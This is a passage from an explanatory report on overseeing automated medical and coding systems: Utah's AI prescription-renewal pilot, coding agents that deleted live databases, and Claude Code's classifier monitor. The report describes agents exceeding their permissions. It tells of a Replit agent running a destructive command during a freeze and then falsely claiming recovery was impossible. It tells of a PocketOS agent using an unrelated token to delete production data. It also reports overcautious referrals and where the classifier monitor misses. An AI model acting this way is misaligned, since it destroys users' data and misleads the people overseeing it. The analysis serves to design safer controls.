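| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Given identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. The network needed about a sixth of the computing power, which could matter in a small, battery-powered pump.

A network trained to imitate another controller is easier to test than one that learns to drive from recordings of people, because engineers can feed millions of simulated readings to both controllers and look for the largest disagreement, which is more informative than the average. The trial covered only about 3,600 five-minute cycles with each controller, so it provides little evidence of how the network responds to unusual readings. The main limits on risk were the users' experience, the short sessions and the supervision. For home use, engineers could apply the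 same dose limits to the network's output as to a formula's.

### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for these programs in 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ. Its special controls, the conditions that every product in the category must meet, include the following:

- The maker must supply clinical data that represent the intended users, and a study showing that those users can operate the system safely.
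- The program may take glucose readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this kind of connection, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
- The maker must show that treatment stays safe when the connection between devices fails and when it returns.
- The maker must trace each hazard to a measure that controls it and show that the measure works in the finished product.
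- The program must keep a record of its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions and alarms.

The conditions on sensors address the false reading that the subtraction can't catch. They don't exclude neural networks or set a maximum dose, so each maker has to choose its own limits and justify them with evidence. The FDA can also require a maker to collect data after the product goes on sale, to look for harms too rare for a trial to find.

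### Prescription renewals in Utah

The FDA has taken a different position on Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people in Utah. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The safeguards are therefore mostly in a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

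A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software compares the names, then queries Surescripts, a US prescription network, for a more recent prescription. The patient then reports whether the drug is working and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

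The software refers the case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information, a complicated history or signs of a drug-related problem, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that when an Axios reporter requested a normally eligible drug they had recently refilled, the system refused and transferred the request to a video call with a doctor.

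The contract also limits which drugs the system can renew. The original list had 192, with no controlled substances such as opioids. Doctronic left out all injectables for safety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the system can't renew insulin. The list is a form of least privilege, since it stops the system from renewing excluded drugs even when its assessment of the patient is wrong. But permitted drugs can still harm some patients. Metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, suits most patients but can harm someone whose kidneys are failing. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

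The contract relaxes physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

(Fierce Healthcare describes phase 2 as a 10% sample, which doesn't match the contract.)

### The licensing board's objection

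The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, writing that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes the board's main argument, that each renewal needs a fresh assessment and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and let the pilot continue. That answers the board's concern about a system that authorises renewals on its own, but only for phase 1.

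Doctronic gives a better answer in its proposal, which says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Where that is true, a system that asks about side effects at every renewal may do more checking than the patient gets now. Delayed renewals also do harm if patients run out of tablets, but the pilot hasn't yet shown that it prevents this harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

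By then nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its doctors and its software above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that attacked the system found vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### Five months of reviews

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

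Of every 100 requests, physicians would presumably have renewed about 74 straight away. The AI needlessly referred about nine of those, a false-block rate of roughly 12%. In the other 26 or so, physicians wanted something more, such as a blood test, and the AI had recommended renewal in about six of them. Counting all six as misses gives a miss rate of about 25%, but a request for a blood test doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone.

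Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, with at least one of two physicians approving 97% of all recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had disputed, so this procedure could only raise the score. The second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of those disputes, which shows that doctors also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the licensing board say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another.

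The reviewers were all Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the software and the doctor would probably have made the same mistake. A medical record from the patient's usual clinic would be a more independent source. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed requiring access to such records as a condition of the pilot, and the state's slides list better record access among its improvements.

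### What 250 cases can show

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful error. If the true rate of harmful errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.2%

A system that harms one patient in 84 would therefore have a 5% chance of passing the test. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n.

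| Cases without a harmful error | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0%, or 1 in 34 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 420 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. But if one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, 250 cases have only a 22% chance of including at least one, and the system would make about 100 harmful renewals in its next 100,000.

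The same arithmetic applies to the insulin trials. Brown and colleagues' 112 users went through roughly five million five-minute cycles, which is strong evidence about everyday control. Severe lows, though, are better counted per person, because one person's cycles resemble each other. Even with no severe lows among the 112 users, the true rate could be as high as 2.6% over six months.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful error. If they notice half, the limit after 250 cases doubles to 2.4%. Doctors who see mostly sound renewals may start approving them out of habit.

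It also assumes that the next patients will resemble the first ones. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 cases average little more than one per drug, and common drugs such as statins could account for most of them. Utah has tightened this part of the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, as well as state approval, before it can move to phase 2. The original list puts five drugs in the class that prevents blood clots. If the state uses those classes as its groups, each of the five would get 50 reviews on average, and 50 clean cases can't rule out a rate of 5.8%.

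Finally, the software has to stay the same for the old reviews to fully apply. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals and make fewer needless referrals, now that it knows which referrals were overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford raised a related concern about companies that change a tool substantially after a customer has accepted it. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. The state now says that patients keep their right to sue and that each renewal carries a licensed physician's name.

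### When to review less

Reviewing every decision indefinitely would remove much of the reason for automating. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. At an assumed $150 an hour for a physician's time, a two-minute review would cost $5, more than the price of the renewal.

Reviewing decisions afterwards, as in phase 2, saves waiting time but no labour. It works better for tablets than for insulin. A doctor who finds a mistaken renewal of a cholesterol drug the next day can phone the patient, who has probably taken only one of the 90 tablets, whereas a mistaken insulin dose may cause harm within an hour or two.

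The monthly sample in phase 3 saves labour but often misses rare errors. If the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten are harmful, a random 5% sample will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35%. Doctronic's reviewers would find more by concentrating on blood thinners, patients who take many drugs, and cases the AI nearly referred.

Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months into the pilot. Utah has removed two drugs from its list: butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and the state says any continuation requires a decision.

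Utah has approved other pilots with phased review. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI will also renew prescriptions, from a list of about 148 drugs that starts with lower-risk ones. Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic's by choosing a new treatment for acne, yet it needs fewer reviews. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10% each month.

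If all 500 of those patients are unharmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for Nolla, which prescribes only creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For a blood thinner, the same rate could mean six serious bleeds in every 1,000 renewals.

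## Coding agents that deleted live databases: limiting access instead of judging actions

A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands to build and test it, may issue hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and many of its users couldn't judge them even if they had the time. Instead of reviewing each command, developers can limit what the commands can reach, so a bad one does little damage. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, those limits were missing or too loose, and an agent reportedly deleted something nobody had asked it to delete.

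### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent builds apps from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with it. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the app used one database for both testing and live records, and the agent could change it directly. SaaStr admits it had never considered that the two might share a database.

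Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions and told the agent not to change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission. SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, but in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the eleven warnings seem to be about the agent's habit of inventing data.

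During the freeze, the agent ran `npm run db:push`. A command with this name usually changes a database's tables to match the definitions in the app's code, and it can delete tables. The app lost its records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". The model generated this explanation after the event, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

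The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, typically kept up to seven days of changes and could restore a database to any moment in that period. If Lemkin had believed the agent and not tried a rollback within a week, he might have lost the data permanently.

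The harm was smaller than some headlines suggested. In *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, The Stack points out that Replit's beginner's guide already described rollback, and doubts that such a new app should be called "production", the usual word for a live system. heise online describes it as a demo app containing real data and reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but according to SaaStr, 100 hours was the time spent building before the deletion.

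### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post quoted by NDTV. Within days he had announced several changes, which would have affected different steps of the incident:

| Change | Likely effect in July |
|---|---|
| Separate development and live databases, with the agent confined to development | The command would have damaged only test data |
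| A planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them | No command would have run while Lemkin was using this mode |
| Agent access to Replit's documentation | The false answer about rollback would have been less likely |
| Easier one-click restore | The deletion would still have happened, but Lemkin could have recovered sooner |

Only separate databases would have protected the live records without relying on Lemkin to choose the right mode. SaaStr notes that planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze, because the agent can change code again as soon as the user returns to building. Enforcing a freeze requires a lock outside the agent that blocks changes until a person removes it.

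According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the development database's structure to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the new name when asked, Replit drops the old column's data. So a destructive change can still reach live records, but a person approves each release rather than each command.

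### PocketOS, April 2026

Separate databases offer little protection if the agent can find a password to the live one. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a rehearsal version of the live system, when a login failed to match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk rented from the hosting company Railway.

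To do this, the agent took an access token, which works like a password for programs, from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to PocketOS's Railway account. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the live database. The whole thing took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some of the story comes from the chatbot, but Railway has confirmed the request and the token.

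Crane thought the backups were gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume, so he restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data. Railway engineer Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the volume's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups for every customer at another site.

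Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens existed. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project, or environment, such as staging, but conceded that the easiest route produced the broadest token. A staging token would not have worked on the live volume. But Crane also needed to limit which actions a token could perform, and these settings only limit where it works. Railway offers more detailed permissions for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf.

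Railway already held volumes for 48 hours when users deleted them through its website, but a deletion request sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway removed this difference after the incident and announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, unnamed employees told the newspaper that Kiro ran into a problem while working autonomously and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make changes, but The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that the agent had its operator's permissions, which were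 too broad because of a human error.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It wrote that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

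flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* argues that this reply confirms the story it claims to correct. On the sequence of events, the accounts mostly fit together. Amazon's reply doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the press accounts include the faulty permissions. Without either the agent's choice or the excessive access, the outage would probably not have happened. The two sides do conflict over the second outage and over what to blame for the first.

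Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer asked to fix a small problem would probably do so much less often. Amazon hasn't published figures that compare the two. If agents delete things more readily than engineers do, permissions that were acceptable for engineers may be too broad for agents. The agent's behaviour determines how often harmful actions occur (p in the cost formula), and its access determines how much damage each one can do (L). Reducing either lowers the average loss.

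Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A reviewer can ask whether the task needs that access and doesn't have to judge the commands that follow.

### One command against six protections

Take an invented shop whose agent mistakenly issues this command in SQL, the standard language for working with databases:

`DROP TABLE customers;`

`DROP TABLE customers;` deletes the customer table and everything in it. Under least privilege, the agent logs in as a database user that can read and add customers but doesn't own the table. A PostgreSQL database server would reject the command from that user. If the agent also needs permission to update customers, it could still wipe every email address with `UPDATE customers SET email = NULL;`.

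When test and live systems are separate, the agent connects to a test database. The command still runs, but it deletes made-up customer records, which the developer can reload. The real table is safe unless the agent obtains a login for the live database, as one did at PocketOS.

Short-lived credentials reduce this danger. Suppose a developer gets a password at two o'clock to change the live database, and it expires after 15 minutes. If an agent finds the password in a file at three, the server rejects the login before the agent can send a command, but at ten past two the agent could still log in and delete the customer table. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk.

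In a sandbox, the agent sees the app's code and a test database but none of the developer's other files, so there may be no live password to find. The network settings can also block connections to the live database, so the command can't reach it even with a valid password. How well this works depends on the strength of the isolation. Cognition runs its coding agent, Devin, in virtual machines, which simulate whole computers, because it considers containers, a lighter form of isolation, too weak for code it can't trust. In 2026, test agents at several laboratories reached real systems from environments thought to be isolated. Live passwords therefore still need tight limits, even if the agent shouldn't be able to use them.

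With delayed deletion, the system accepts a request to delete data but carries it out later. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to whole volumes, so it wouldn't save a table dropped inside one. The shop could forbid the agent to drop tables and give it a tool that moves unwanted ones to a holding area, which another program empties after two days. If the agent moves the customer table, the website breaks at once and staff put the table back. They might not miss a table used only for the annual accounts until after it had been permanently deleted. The delay also fails if the agent can skip it. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that holds deleted items for 30 days, but users can empty it immediately.

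If the command gets past all these protections, the shop needs a backup that none of the agent's credentials can delete. Suppose the agent drops the table at 2:03 pm. Staff can restore the whole database as it was at 2:02, but they would lose any orders placed since. It is usually better to restore the backup as a separate copy and transfer only the missing table to the live database. Staff should practise this in advance. In *Lost of database records*, an unverified post on Replit's forum, a user reported that the restore function had failed and that support still hadn't fixed it when the seven-day history was about to expire.

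### Inspecting commands before they run

A filter can also examine the command itself, as Yuan and colleagues' tool does. The tool delayed 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that exceptions for particular tools could prevent the filter's false blocks. But the filter's 1.2% false-block rate comes from mostly ordinary work, such as reading files and looking up records, and could be higher for a coding agent that changes tables and runs installation scripts all day. Even at 1.2%, a session of 100 harmless calls has a 70% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent.

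The filter's database patterns target SQL injection, in which an attacker hides extra instructions inside a query. A plain `DROP TABLE customers;` isn't an injection, so the shop would probably need to write its own policy against it. The command in the Replit incident, `npm run db:push`, contains no SQL for the filter to inspect, because another program generates the SQL later. The PocketOS request resembles one of the filter's patterns, a common download command followed by a web address, so the filter might have held it for a person to review. But developers use the same command for many harmless purposes.

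A database server enforces permissions on every command, whichever program sent it, so this protection doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous command. Filters that check each command are more useful when the agent needs access that could also be used to cause harm. For example, an agent that deletes old orders needs permission to delete orders, and only a check on the individual command can stop it from deleting this week's.

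### The cost of restricted access

Someone has to decide what access each agent needs, create the accounts and revise them as the work changes. Restrictions can also make legitimate work impossible. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a Replit user with decades of database experience wanted to turn a text field in the live database into a fixed list of choices. This normally takes a script that changes the field and its existing data together, but the user could find no way to run one after Replit separated the development and production databases.

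People who find restrictions inconvenient may remove them. A participant in another forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, accepts the reasons for separate databases but calls them "a little annoying" during active development. Others suggest connecting the live app to the development database, or asking the agent to write a script that copies test data into the live one. The first workaround would undo Replit's main protection by giving the agent direct access to live records again. Crane's token also allowed more access than the task required, though he wasn't trying to get around a restriction when he created it.

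Developers have less reason to work around a restriction if the safe option is quick. The company fn2 gives each new version of its app a disposable database, copied from a prepared original. fn2's *Forking Postgres in 300ms* reports that each copy takes about 300 milliseconds to create and nine running at once used only 454 megabytes of disk space. Each copy stores only its differences from the original.

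### Letting reversible actions run unchecked

The case for letting agents act without prior checks is also stronger when their environments are easy to copy. Columbia DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) gives developers a common set of commands for saving and restoring an agent's environment. The agent can then try a risky installation, and the developer can restore the saved state if it fails. Abdelwahab argues for a similar approach at Railway, which aims to make every action reversible and slow down the destructive ones.

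Suppose that one command in 500 damages a test environment and that restoring it costs $2 of a developer's time. The average loss is 0.4 cents per command, so a check that costs one cent per command costs more than it saves, even if it catches every error. If the same mistakes hit a live database and each costs $5,000 to repair, the average loss is $10 per command, and the check is well worth one cent.

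The argument only works if somebody notices the damage while a good copy still exists. A dropped customer table brings the website down within seconds, but a command that slightly changes old prices may go unnoticed for months, after a seven-day history has expired. The copy must also include everything the action changed. PocketOS's three-month-old backup didn't contain its newest customers, but its payment company, Stripe, kept charging them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

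Backups can't undo some effects. If an agent publishes customers' addresses, restoring the website doesn't delete the copies that strangers have already made. An email telling 10,000 people that their accounts are closed stays in their inboxes. An agent restored to a point before it sent the email may send it again, because its environment contains no record of the first one. At PocketOS, Railway eventually recovered the records, but the rental firms had already spent Saturday morning with customers at the counter whose bookings they couldn't look up.

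An agent can therefore work on a copy without prior checks if it can't leave that copy and the copy holds no sensitive data. Actions that affect other people or release information still need a check beforehand, even when the organisation can restore all its own files.

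## Claude Code: approval by people, by a classifier or by nobody

Sandboxes and access limits reduce the damage a coding agent can do. But some tasks need access that could cause harm, so someone or something has to decide which commands may run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a person can approve each command, a classifier can review it, or it can run with almost no check. Anthropic has published miss rates for people and for the classifier.

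### Three ways to run a command

Manual mode was Claude Code's original default. In this mode, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. A developer who starts a long task can't walk away, because the agent may need approval a minute later.

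In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code runs almost everything without asking for approval. It still blocks commands that the user has forbidden with a deny rule and, unless the user turns this off, asks before deleting critical directories. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for one business plan and warned that it might still allow some risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained the design in March 2026. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. By November, interactive sessions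 on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by a script or configured for US health-privacy law still begin in Manual mode.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule written by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter.
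2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Many users have also written very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program. A Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command, so Claude Code suspends these rules in auto mode. Otherwise, the classifier would never review some of the most dangerous commands.

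The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, fast stage, it outputs only a yes or no on whether to block the action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. This second stage takes more computation, but it runs only on flagged actions and can reuse most of the processing from the first.

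At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that Claude couldn't use them to influence the classifier toward a bad decision, a weakness that Li and colleagues found in other permission monitors. Claude still partly controls the classifier's input because it writes the commands. Leaving out the tool output keeps most hostile text in web pages and files from reaching the classifier, and a separate filter warns Claude about such text.

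The classifier loses useful information as a result. If a user writes "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs before choosing this one. The classifier did worse on a set of real harmful actions when it was also given Claude's explanations and the tool output. It missed the fewest harmful actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts that don't depend on Claude's account, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

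The written policy has more than twenty rules about what to block, and users can adjust them. Under the policy, anything the user hasn't asked for is unauthorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a project). Claude found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because deletion is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

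In another case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which the classifier blocked. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask.

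### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 ordinary calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real harmful actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

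The slower stage reviews only actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can't catch harmful actions that the fast stage missed. It reduces false blocks by releasing harmless actions, but it also increases misses because it sometimes releases harmful ones.

If nearly all calls are harmless, the fast stage alone would wrongly block about 43 of every 500 calls checked, and both stages together would wrongly block about two. An average session would reach the limit of twenty blocks, when approval prompts return, after about 235 calls with the fast stage alone and about 5,000 with both stages.

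Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 500 calls has an 87% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. Auto mode makes these errors tolerable by letting Claude try another way, much as the cooling controller takes its next-best setting.

The increase in misses is less certain because it is based on 52 cases. A rate of 17% is nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so that rate is presumably an average over several runs. The two rates differ by five or six cases.

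The interval also accounts only for chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a project's code), and Claude might respond with a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The classifier would then accept the clean-up request as permission for this much more drastic action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that was better overall.

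Suppose 100 of every 100,000 checked calls are harmful. At Anthropic's measured rates, the fast stage alone would stop about 8,500 harmless calls and miss about seven harmful ones. Both stages together would stop about 400 harmless calls and miss about 17 harmful ones. The second stage avoids nearly 800 false blocks for each extra harmful action it lets through. If a false block cost only one cent for a retry, the second stage would not be worth using when a harmful action cost more than about $8. But frequent false blocks also bring back the approval prompts and may lead developers to turn off the checks, so a false block probably costs much more than one cent.

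### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic wrote in March that a check with a 17% miss rate was substantially better than no checks but arguably worse than careful human approval. It later measured how carefully people approve commands.

For this study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

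The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
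| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is too large for sampling error to explain, but there are other reasons for caution. Anthropic designed the study, chose the commands and sells the product that did better. The testers were also working outside their own projects, and a developer whose customer records are at stake has more reason to read a prompt than a tester whose mistakes do no harm. But a developer with a deadline may click through prompts even faster than a paid tester.

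The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false blocks, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March results suggest that auto mode's false-block rate is low, but Anthropic has since changed the classifier and has published no false-block rate for the version in this study. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

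### Adding a person to the classifier

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so a person would have to answer every prompt to add 0.6 percentage points. For someone who already approves commands by hand, adding the classifier would raise the share stopped from 13.6% to 89.6%.

The gain was small partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16. They refused only six, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Such a difference would rarely arise by chance if the 1,053 commands were unrelated. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few that were hard to recognise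 could account for most of the overlap.

Even if their errors were independent, the two checks together would have stopped only 90.5%, mainly because the testers missed so much. If a careful reviewer could catch 80% of the commands that the classifier allows, the total would rise to about 98%. The value of a second check therefore depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches, which its overall miss rate may not predict well.

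It also matters whether a person can overrule the classifier. The testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that it blocked. If auto mode had asked them to confirm each block instead of sending Claude to find another way, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13%, would have been stopped.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested an arrangement of this kind. The study's 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in that group blocked 54% of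 the seven, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. The model saved people time but did not lead them to block more of the actions that went too far.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Participants chose "ask me" for most of their rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes.

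Yan's participants refused at a far higher rate than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions they saw went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among routine ones. How often people miss a bad action depends heavily on what the approval prompts show and how often they contain something that should be refused.

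### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to prompts as they answer more of them. In the tester study, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout. Some of the human decline may be a selection effect, because testers who clicked through prompts quickly would reach 50 sooner.

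The same pattern appears in everyday use, where Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read some of its requests and disagree with them. Developers have opinions about the decisions in a plan, and they see a plan once per task instead of dozens of times. They can also reject a plan for its design as well as its danger, so the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates doesn't directly measure lost attention.

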